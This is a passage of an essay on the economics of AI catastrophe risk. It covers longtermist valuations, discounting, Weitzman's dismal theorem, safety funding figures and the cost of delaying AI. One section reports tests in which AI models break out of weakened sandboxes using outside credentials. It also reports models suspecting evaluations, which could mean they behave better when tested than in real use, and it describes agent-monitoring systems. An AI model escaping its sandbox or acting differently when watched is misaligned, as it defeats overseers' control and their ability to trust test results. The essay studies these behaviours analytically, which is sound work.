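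Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill went further in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Their main estimate was 10^24 future lives, which depends on humanity spreading beyond Earth or on the creation of digital minds. They supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then do as much good, on average, as saving a trillion lives. With only 10^14 future lives, $100 would still do as much good as saving a hundred lives.

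Such figures require a ρ of almost zero. If population and well-being stay constant, a ρ of 3% makes the whole future worth about 34 years of the present, and even Stern's 0.1% makes it worth only about 1,000 years. The lecture in the Australian Treasury's collection shows why many people still dislike high rates. At 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people now alive. This is a good reason not to apply a discount rate meant for money to human lives, but it does not show that ρ must be zero.

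Shulman and Thornley give examples of sacrifices they expect voters to reject. A government guided by the longtermist argument might pay researchers large salaries to leave risky fields, or build deep underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from the rest of the world. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. They also warn longtermists against valuing a programme by the trillions of lives it might make possible and then comparing that value with official thresholds meant for people now alive.

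### A risky future is a short one

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the longtermists' starting point for the sake of argument but questions their arithmetic. He argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that preventing extinction this century has enormous value only if humanity is then likely to survive for a very long time.

Suppose each century of human life has value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, q. If humanity gets through this century, it secures v now, has a probability of 1 − q of securing the next v, and so on:

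v + (1 − q)v + (1 − q)²v + … = v/q

Now suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves all later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × q, and its value is

(f × q) × (v/q) = f × v

The level of risk cancels out, so it doesn't affect the programme's value. At 20% a century, removing a tenth of this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, but humanity can expect only about five more centuries. At 1% a century, the same proportional cut adds a tenth of a point, but humanity can expect about a hundred more centuries. Either way, the programme is worth a tenth of v, or ten years of human life at its present level. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth a single century, which is a great deal but far less than 10^16 lives.

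Thorstad's result is a problem for people who combine pessimistic forecasts with claims of astronomical stakes. The higher they estimate the risk in every century, the shorter the future they can hope to save. Assuming that life keeps improving helps their case only modestly. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, the value of the programme rises to f × v/q. At a risk of 20% a century (q = 0.2), that is only five times its value without improvement.

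### A temporary period of high risk

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay the same. Humanity may be passing through a short dangerous period, which writers often call the "time of perils", after which the risk falls and stays low. If it falls to s from the next century onwards, the programme is worth

f × q × v/s

The result now depends on s. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century, and a programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would lower it to 9.9%.

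| Risk in every later century | Value of the programme, in years of present human life |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 |

The value is astronomical only if the risk falls by several orders of magnitude and stays that low for thousands of centuries. The length of the dangerous period matters much less. If the 10% risk lasted for ten centuries before falling to 1 in 10,000, the programme would be worth about 390 years instead of 1,000.

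There are some reasons to expect the risk to fall. Settlements on other planets could survive a disaster on Earth, and AI might protect people from other dangers if they learn to control it. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes economic models in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer. In one, faster growth raises the yearly danger but can still improve the odds of survival, because humanity sooner becomes rich enough to protect itself and spends fewer years at risk.

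Thorstad doubts that such arguments support a large enough fall in risk, and he seems right. Settlements on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile AI that could follow people there. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament forecast almost no fall in risk between 2030 and 2100. Their forecasts end in 2100, so they neither rule out a safer 22nd century nor provide evidence for one.

However, the long-run future can change a decision even if its value is less than astronomical. Clancy asks whether it is good to speed up science if science will also make engineered pandemics easier. With specialists' forecasts of extinction, one version of the model finds that faster science does more harm than good once the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction are 140 times lower, so the future would have to be worth vastly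 more to produce the same result. For anyone who gives future people some weight but not overwhelming weight, the decision therefore again depends on the disputed baseline risk.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Future generations are one way to get a huge number into the calculation. Another is to allow for outcomes so bad that they dominate the average. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman came to this idea through Stern's report. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, rejected Stern's discount rate, but thought that uncertainty might justify some of the same conclusions. He proposed to treat climate policy mainly as insurance against a small chance of ruin. (Lomborg answered in the *Clash* interview that insurance pays for a new house after a fire, while cutting emissions pays nobody back.)

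In 2009 Weitzman turned the idea into what he called a dismal theorem. It has four steps.

1. The poorer people are, the more an extra dollar is worth to them. With η at 2, each halving of consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable.
2. Nobody knows exactly how likely the extreme outcomes are. Scientists have to estimate the spread of possible temperatures from limited data, and their uncertainty about the spread itself makes the extremes more probable. This produces a fat tail.
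3. To find what it is worth paying now for a sure dollar in the future, multiply the value of a dollar in each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results.
4. If the probabilities shrink more slowly than the value of a dollar grows, the sum has no limit.

If each further halving of consumption is one-tenth as likely as the last, the terms of the sum are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on, and they add up to about 1.7. If each halving is half as likely, the terms are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. In the second case, society should apparently give up almost everything today to secure a little more in the worst future.

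Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite price, so he put a limit on the loss and found that the answer depended heavily on where he put it. He mainly concluded that a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out unlikely, extreme outcomes can look precise while omitting most of what matters. This is a more serious version of Schneider's complaint about missing ranges.

### Where the theorem fails

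Bet On It's *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* summarises Nordhaus's reply to Weitzman, as reported in a book by the science journalist Ronald Bailey. Nordhaus pointed out that, by Weitzman's reasoning, the world should pay $10 trillion to avoid a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Weitzman's theorem requires a sufficiently fat tail and a value of an extra dollar that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

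Nordhaus also objected that people can change course when they see a disaster coming. He defined a climate catastrophe as a drop of at least half in world consumption per person, and looked for settings of his model that would produce one. The model produced one only when the climate was extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, damage rose rapidly past a tipping point at 3°C, and nobody tried to respond. Even then, people had eighty years to end emissions.

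His first objection applies fully to AI extinction, at least for people now alive. The most they can lose is their lives, which for 340 million Americans at $10 million each comes to $3,400 trillion. Uncertainty about the probability of extinction does not raise this maximum. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% can use the average, about 10%, and get a finite expected loss. According to the lecture from the Australian Treasury, Jones's case for spending does not rely on the dismal theorem.

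The objection about changing course is much weaker for AI. If AI abilities keep growing at the rate METR measured, a government that waits for clear signs of danger may have months to respond instead of eighty years.

The economist Robert Pindyck made a different criticism, which applies to Nordhaus as much as to Weitzman. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argued that the models' damage functions, the equations that convert warming into lost income, have no basis in theory or data. Economists can observe the effects of small changes in temperature, but not of 6°C of warming. According to Ecoshock, Nordhaus's model put the loss at 1% of GDP for 2°C, 4% for 4°C and 8 to 9% for 6°C. Such a smooth curve practically rules out a catastrophe before the analysis begins, which makes the eighty years less reassuring.

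The equation linking spending to safety in economic models of AI risk has the same weakness, as Jones's two conflicting guesses about effectiveness show. For climate policy, Pindyck advised dropping the elaborate models and openly stating rough judgements of how likely a few plausible catastrophes are, how bad they would be and how much a policy would help. A break-even calculation takes much the same approach.

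### Extreme outcomes of drastic policies

Bailey asked why nobody had applied the dismal theorem to the chance that bad government policy would wreck civilisation. The Bet On It post quotes the question with approval and predicts that climate activists will dismiss it as a debating trick. The question deserves to be taken seriously, because a world authority strong enough to stop every large AI project could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. A long halt could also leave people without the tools to survive some other disaster.

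In his reply to Stern, Nordhaus wrote that if governments cared almost as much about the distant future as about the present, some might start wars now over weapons that could spread a century later, or over speculative technologies three centuries away. People who would threaten war to stop a rival's AI project reason in nearly the same way.

Lomborg drew a stronger conclusion from a similar thought. He said in the *Clash* interview that speculative disasters are possible in both directions, so without good information they don't support either one. That goes too far, because the dangers on each side may not be equal and have to be compared for each policy. Paying researchers to test AI models has no obvious way of leading to tyranny, so Bailey's question hardly affects it. A permanent worldwide ban backed by force could lead to tyranny, so its supporters have to count the ban's worst outcomes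 as well as AI's.

### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a large reward. Pascal does not believe him. The mugger raises the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest gives the bargain a positive expected value, so someone who always maximises expected value has to hand over the wallet.

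Longtermist calculations can take the same form. With 10^24 future lives valued at $10 million each, spending $1 billion would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^22. No evidence could distinguish such a reduction from no change, or from an equally small increase. Almost any project that claims to help save humanity would pass this kind of cost-benefit test.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. But a large danger can be divided into many small ones, each below the threshold, as in Johnson's argument about a thousand separate risks. Another response is to cap how good any outcome can be, so that eventually further billions of happy lives count for almost nothing. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that, whatever theory we adopt, we must either pursue tiny chances of enormous gains, sometimes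 refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Critics who dismiss all concern about AI catastrophe as Pascal's mugging are mistaken if the baseline risk is between 0.1% and 20%, since people insure their houses against less likely dangers. A single programme would change the risk by much less than the total, but so does wearing a seat belt on one journey. The objection applies only when the assumed payoff is so large that any reduction in risk, however small, would justify the spending.

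### Counting only people now alive

Counting only people now alive avoids most of these difficulties. It leaves no need to answer Parfit's question about people who are never born. It also avoids Thorstad's objection, because an estimate that includes only the value of present lives does not depend on later centuries being safe. Since the loss has a ceiling, the total cannot become infinite as it does in the dismal theorem, and the break-even risk reduction for $1 billion of spending is about 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10^22.

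Leaving out future generations weakens the case for spending, but Shulman and Thornley's programme still passes a cost-benefit test when only Americans already alive count. The result should therefore persuade people who disagree about how much future generations matter, and leaving those generations out of the calculation does not imply that they don't matter.

Counting only people alive today gives very little weight to a catastrophe in the 2090s, because most of them will have died of something else by 2100. The restriction therefore works like a high discount rate, and anyone who expects AI to become dangerous that late still has to decide how much weight to give later generations.

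Bailey's question also remains for drastic policies, because people now alive would suffer under a tyranny or die because a medicine was delayed. Pindyck's objection still applies to every policy, since even an analysis that leaves out future people and caps the loss requires an estimate of how much a billion dollars would lower the risk, and so far the economists have mostly guessed.

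## What is spent on AI safety and what it buys

The world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. In 2026 a single foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects to commit more than a hundred times as much. The foundation helped fund the survey of AI researchers, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

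*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These are promises, and some cover several years. Epoch AI, for instance, will get $68 million over three years, partly for collecting data on AI, which not everyone would call safety work.

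### Adding up the money

The other philanthropic funders are much smaller. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from July 2026, reports that the recorded giving of Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, rose by $177 million in the first half of the year. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million this year, though not all of it for AI safety. Three smaller funds together add perhaps $50 million. If Longview keeps up its pace, philanthropy will commit about $1.5 billion in 2026. The digest warns that some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

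The same sum for 2025 is about $450 million, so philanthropic commitments have roughly tripled in a year. The 2025 total includes about $29 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave 86% of its $34 million to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

Figures for government spending are poor. *Safety Research & Resources*, a page on a machine-written wiki, lists $100 million for Britain's AI institute, $50 million for Canada's and $10 million for America's. It gives only the year each institute began, so these may not be yearly budgets. It puts the world total for safety research at $250 million to $400 million. *Safety Spending at Scale*, another page on the same wiki, puts the 2025 total at $700 million to $1.25 billion, including $150 million to $250 million from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that philanthropic estimate, so neither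 total is reliable.

None of the leading AI companies appears to publish a yearly safety budget in dollars. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's own estimate of 6%, which covers a single week. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) notes Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the 6% doesn't measure its total effort on safety.

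Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how much they spend on research computing or what share of it goes to safety, so any outside estimate in dollars has to assume both numbers. If the companies together spent $50 billion a year on research computing, and each used 6% of it for safety, the safety portion would be $3 billion a year, excluding salaries.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate the share from what companies publish, using an AI model to sort research titles into safety and other work. But Google DeepMind's list contains papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's contain posts they chose to display on their websites. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose that each company log every computing job and let auditors check the log. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.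 Auditors could then tell whether a company had halved its work on making models more capable, but the error could exceed a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

Each row below adds something to the row above it.

| What counts as safety work | Total for 2026 | Basis of the added sum |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants for AI safety | $1.5 billion | Announcements, partly projected |
| Coefficient Giving's grants against pandemics | $1.7 billion | Announcement, for the year so far |
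| Government institutes | $1.8 billion | The wiki's guess of $100 million to $200 million |
| Research computing inside companies | $4.8 billion | The assumption above |
| Everything the OpenAI Foundation plans to give | $5.8 billion | A plan covering all its causes |

The last row shows how easily unrelated spending can inflate a total. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds work on the safety of AI models. But it also gave over $125 million for medical and biological datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*), and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local charities that will share $50 million. Both may be excellent uses of money, but they have nothing to do with catastrophe. A fair range for 2026 is $1.5 billion to about $5 billion, and the upper figure is mostly a guess.

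Both figures are small compared with investment in AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which is based on company filings, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $376 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At the latest pace they will spend about $700 billion this year, between 140 and 470 times the spending on safety, though the filings don't separate AI from other data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The wiki gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between investment in AI's abilities and in its safety, which it attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On these figures, that ratio is far too high for 2026. Safety spending is between 0.001% and 0.004% of world GDP.

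### Underfunded by a factor of a thousand?

A small share does not by itself show underfunding, since the world also spends very little on watching for asteroids and that may be about right. The claim that AI safety gets less than a thousandth of what it should comes from comparing a spending total with Jones's results. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) put world spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. Impatient_Longtermist interpreted Jones as recommending $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States alone, which is 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

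The $100 million figure was already too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year, and it is now badly out of date. The other half of the comparison relies on Jones's mixed units. Below are several estimates of optimal annual US spending, with the model's results in consistent units.

| Source of the target | Best yearly spending | Multiple of $1.5 billion | Multiple of $5 billion |
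|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's full model, 1% risk over the decade | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jones's shortcut, 1% risk | $34 billion | 23 | 7 |
| Jones's slides of August 2025 | $100 billion | 67 | 20 |
| 1% of US GDP | $290 billion | 190 | 58 |
| Jones's full model, 5% risk | $2.4 trillion | 1,600 | 480 |

The thousandfold claim holds only for someone who puts the risk at about 5% within ten years, accepts Jones's curve for what money achieves and counts little besides grants as safety work. On the same curve, a 1% risk implies that the world already spends too much. The shortcut supports at most a shortfall of about twentyfold at that risk. This would still be serious, and it would be larger if the calculation also counted lives in other countries, but it depends on a guess about effectiveness for which Jones offers no measurement.

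### What experiments have measured

Researchers have measured how safety methods change the behaviour of AI models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents found ways to reduce all ten of the failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models that anyone can download. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers.

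This is good evidence that effort can reduce a failure once somebody knows how to measure it. An experimenter can compare the same small model with and without the treatment, so there is little doubt about the cause. But the failures were chosen because they were well understood, and the small models were far less capable than the systems people worry about.

Tests of Anthropic's own leading models measure something closer to the danger but give less evidence of what caused the results. The company puts a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that testers have deliberately weakened, and counts how often the model uses passwords or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and a third model,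 Opus 5.5, in 3.3%.

A twelvefold fall in a few months is impressive, and it probably means fewer incidents like the real break-ins of 2026, because the behaviour resembles what happened in them. But Mythos 5.2 differs from Mythos 5 in many ways, so crediting the whole fall to safety spending would be like crediting the Clean Air Act with all the improvement in London's air.

Anthropic also publishes figures for the systems that monitor its agents. According to IT之家, one system checked more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 21,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. These figures don't show what share of dangerous actions the systems catch, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

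None of these results comes with a price. Without one, even a perfect measurement of the effect leaves the effectiveness of spending half unknown.

### From a better score to a safer world

Even if the price were known, an analyst would still have to estimate how much a lower sandbox score reduces the probability that a model attempts something terrible, gets past every defence and does lasting damage.

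How much cutting a model's rate of misbehavior from 39% to 3.1% reduces the risk of disaster depends on how many opportunities the model has to misbehave and how many times it must succeed. If the scenarios are independent, a model that misbehaves in 3.1% of them has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred. For a model at 39%, the chance is practically 100%. If a single success were enough for disaster, the twelvefold improvement would therefore have barely reduced the risk. If disaster required three successes in a row, that sequence would have become about 2,000 times less likely. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the kind of catastrophe, and the test score doesn't distinguish between them.

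Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and they suspect it increasingly often. Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more than other recent Claude models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it does what people intend) in 96% of cases. A model might break the rules 40% of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of cases, testers would record a failure rate of 1.6%, although the rate in real use could be 40%. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is like this, and a model can consider that it is in a test without acting any differently. But if the failure rate falls while suspicion of testing rises, those two trends alone can't show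 whether models are becoming safer or only behaving better when they suspect a test.

The third gap is between the failures researchers know about and the one that ends in catastrophe, which may not be among them. Suppose $1 billion halves, in tests, the frequency of a behaviour that accounts for a tenth of a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the whole improvement carries over to the real world, the risk falls by 0.05 percentage points, or 500 in a million. If only a thousandth of it carries over, the risk falls by 0.5 in a million, which is still slightly above the break-even figure for $1 billion of about 0.3 in a million, counting American lives alone. But nobody has measured how much carries over, and it could be none.

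### What people guess $1 billion would do

Existing measurements don't cover catastrophe, so every published figure for the cost of reducing the risk is a guess. Coefficient Giving's announcement doesn't include one. It describes the organization's dollar totals as a proxy for how many projects it finds exciting, so they reflect the supply of proposals.

Some people who discuss such grants online have stated how much risk reduction they would expect for their money. In one forum discussion of how to compare causes, a participant collected several of these thresholds and found a median of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about 217 in a million for each $1 billion. The table lists this median beside guesses by Jones, by Shulman and Thornley, and by Greaves and MacAskill, all converted to the same unit.

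| Guess | Fall in risk for $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Jones's full model, 1% risk, first dollars | 0.12 in a million |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | 2.5 in a million |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 10 in a million |
| Shulman and Thornley, more realistic | 12.5 in a million |
| Median threshold in the forum discussion | 217 in a million |
| *Break-even, American lives only* | *0.3 in a million* |
| *Break-even, everyone, in proportion to income* | *0.07 in a million* |

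The guesses span a factor of about 1,800. All but the lowest are above the American break-even figure, and the highest is 700 times that figure. Even the lowest is above break-even if the calculation counts lives worldwide and Americans pay the cost.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the rows measure different things. Shulman and Thornley's programme spends nearly all its money on pandemics. The forum's figure is the least that people would accept before giving, and a project may well fall short of it. The table also probably leaves out pessimists, since people who think safety research achieves nothing have little reason to publish an estimate of its cost-effectiveness.

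Guessing a risk reduction in percentage points also involves assuming a baseline risk. A fall of 217 in a million is about a thousandth of a 20% risk, which sounds modest, but more than a fifth of a 0.1% risk. Hardly anyone believes that $1 billion could remove a fifth of the danger from AI. The participant who collected the thresholds thought it possible that the yearly extinction risk from all causes was 1 in 100 million. At that rate, the total risk over a decade is 0.1 in a million, and eliminating it would not be worth $1 billion to Americans alone.

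More elaborate models have the same problem. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a cross-cause model that compares projects to reduce existential risk with projects in global health and animal welfare. Users must enter the chance that a project makes any difference, the chance that the difference is harmful, and its size. The model then counts benefits over about a thousand years. It helps users see which assumption matters most and usefully makes them consider the chance of harm, but its answer is only as reliable as their inputs. Gan's result, a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, likewise depends on the assumption that safety research produces knowledge which reduces later danger. It shows how much that would be worth if it were true.

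### The first billion and the hundredth

Most of these figures are averages over some sum, and the average can be very different for a budget of $1 billion than for one of $100 billion, because funders try to back the best projects first. Funders also need people, and it is harder to find more people than more money. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is its own staff's time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

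The foundation has responded by speeding up. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. Moving this fast may be right if time is short, but a funder that more than doubles its grants while shortening its checks should expect more of those grants to fail.

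Other evidence suggests that more funding would still be useful. Coefficient Giving turns down many proposals that it considers good, so additional money could presumably fund worthwhile work. New organisations have fixed costs, and training people now may make later spending more useful. *Safety Spending at Scale* suggests that spending combined with deliberate training could transform the field in three to five years. Three to five years is a long time if the AI Futures Project is right to expect AI better than the best human AI researchers in 2027. Amodei likewise argues that prevention needs time to keep up with what models can do.

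Returns to safety spending fall quickly in Jones's shortcut formula but stay nearly steady in the full model. In the shortcut, each doubling of spending removes about 0.7% of the risk. Starting from a 1% risk, the second billion lowers the risk by 69 in a million and the hundredth by 1 in a million. In the full model, the second billion and the hundredth each lower it by 0.12 in a million.

The full model can't show diminishing returns on this scale because Jones scaled its curve to a whole year's GDP, about $29 trillion. A hundred billion dollars is a third of 1% of that, too little for the curve to bend. Jones started from a guess that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the reducible risk, but many other curves would fit that guess equally well. For example, the first $100 billion might remove that half and the remaining $28.9 trillion nothing, which would make the early money about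 200 times as effective as in Jones's model. We therefore can't infer the effect of spending $1 billion from a guess about the effect of spending $29 trillion, an amount nobody will spend on AI safety.

The shortcut fits what grantmakers report much better, though it has the flaw of implying that the first dollar is infinitely effective. Taken at face value for a 1% risk over the decade, it implies that adding $1 billion to spending of $1.5 billion a year is worth about 23 times its cost. An extra billion breaks even when spending is $34 billion a year, and returns about a third of its cost at the $100 billion a year that Jones called straightforward to justify.

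These thresholds may matter soon. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. A tenth of that would more than triple current philanthropic funding for AI safety. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. Lomborg looked for errors wherever a source stood to gain from an alarm. Here the funders would gain from AI's success and the researchers from continued concern, so readers have reason to check for bias in both directions.

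### Safety work that makes AI arrive sooner

Safety spending can also do harm. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. Safety researchers did much to develop this method as a way of getting AI systems to do what people want. It then helped turn raw language models into ChatGPT, whose success attracted much of the money that companies are now spending in the race to build stronger systems.

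It is hard to say whether this made the world more dangerous, because companies might have found another route to a useful chatbot within a year or so. More generally, work that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful, so companies sell more of them and trust them with more. The agents that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe can presumably be used to make models more capable as well as safer. In Gan's model, a company loses little by committing computing power to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work, unless the safety work also advances capability.

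The structure of Rethink Priorities' model shows how much depends on whether spending is more likely to help or harm. Suppose $1 billion has a 10% chance of making any difference, and that the difference would be 100 in a million either way. If it is four times as likely to help as to harm, the expected fall in risk is 6 in a million, twenty times the American break-even figure. At 55 to 45, the expected fall is 1 in a million. At 45 to 55, the programme raises the expected risk, and more spending raises it further. To break even by the American figure, the chance of helping, if the spending makes a difference, has to be above 51.5%. That is easy to meet for research on detecting deception, but perhaps difficult for research that mainly makes AI agents more dependable.

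### Studies that could narrow the range

Much of this ignorance would be cheap to reduce, and AI developers could start by publishing their costs. If Anthropic reported what it spent on the changes between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and what the sandbox score would have been without some of them, there would be at least one data point relating safety spending to results.

AI agents that do safety research also allow an experiment that was never possible with people. Someone could give the same agents the same problem with budgets of $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, repeat each run many times, and measure how quickly the gains from extra spending shrink. Another team should keep a set of failures secret and test whether methods developed on the known failures also reduce the hidden ones, because a method may only teach the model to pass the known tests.

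Monitoring is easier still to study. Testers can plant dangerous actions among ordinary ones and count how many the system catches, which would give a detection rate to go with Anthropic's count of 21,000 blocked actions. To estimate how much awareness of testing affects a model, researchers could compare its behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use in matching situations, and report the difference next to every score.

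When two proposals look equally good and there is money for only one, grantmakers could choose by lot and compare what the funded and rejected teams have done three years later. Forecasters have a poor basis for predicting extinction, but they could predict measurable results, such as next year's rate of break-ins, with and without a given programme, and others could score their predictions. Even together, these methods would not yield a probability of catastrophe, but they could show that a safety technique has no effect outside the tests it was built for, which is reason enough to stop funding it.

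## The cost of slowing AI and the other uses of the money

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to alignment and similar projects. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports both from an essay that Amodei published on 30 November. Moving the staff is spending on safety research, which uses money and skilled people. Postponing the model slows AI down, which also delays whatever good the model would have done. People often price the two together as "safety".

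In *Cool It* (2007), Lomborg opposed deep early cuts in emissions but wanted every country to spend 0.05% of its GDP on research into low-carbon energy, a total of about $25 billion a year. He argued that cheap clean energy would let countries cut emissions later without giving up much growth. The equivalent policy for AI would be to fund safety research generously without slowing development. The analogy is weak on timing, because a better solar panel reduces emissions whenever it arrives, while a method for controlling an AI system is useless if it arrives after people have lost control.

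### Faster growth and longer lives

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in an economics journal in 2024) examines how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI's benefits. In the model, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. Without AI, 1% of people die each year. As with Growiec and Prettner's planner, using AI is worthwhile if well-being with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving its arrival, exceeds well-being without it. The highest acceptable risk depends on θ, which sets how fast extra consumption loses its value, and on whether AI also improves medicine.

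| θ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

(Jones's later slides give a somewhat lower figure for growth alone at a θ of 2.)

Medical progress accounts for nearly all of the acceptable risk when θ is 2 or more, so the main loss from delaying AI would be medical. At a θ of 2, the model gives an acceptable risk of about 26% if AI halves the death rate without raising growth, but only 7.1% if AI brings infinite consumption without medical progress. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are in the same units, since both concern the chance of staying alive, while more consumption adds little to the well-being of people who are already rich.

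These percentages compare using AI now with never using it, so they are a poor guide to a temporary delay. Someone might accept a 29% risk of dying in an operation and still prefer to wait a year for a better surgeon. With a θ of 2 and a starting risk of 1%, the same condition makes a one-year wait worthwhile if the wait lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the wait has to lower the risk by about 0.6 points. Jones left safety spending out of the model and noted that waiting for the risk to fall might be best. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing is sometimes the best choice.

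In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because 170,000 people die every day without it. The analysis considers only people now alive. In the simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, and medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase average life expectancy unless the risk of it killing everyone exceeded 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

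The 97% figure is arithmetically correct, but hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of dying today for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each additional year of life and let the risk fall while people wait. In these models, the best wait is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting gains little if safety hardly improves.

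### One year, counted in lives

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would eventually prevent some share of these deaths, delaying all of that progress by a year would lead to as many additional deaths as AI would eventually prevent each year, however gradually the new treatments come into use. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million of the world's 8.2 billion people on average.

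| Share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk that saves as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.008 points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 points |

Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would lower the risk. If it lowers the risk by between 0.01 and 1 percentage points, it saves between 820,000 and 82 million lives. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost through the delay could therefore be anywhere from 1:38 to 130:1.

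Whether the delay is worth its cost depends partly on the baseline risk. In the middle row, if the baseline risk is 0.1%, the delay has to remove three-quarters of the danger, and it is hard to believe a single year could do that. If the baseline risk is 20%, the delay has to remove less than half a percent of the danger.

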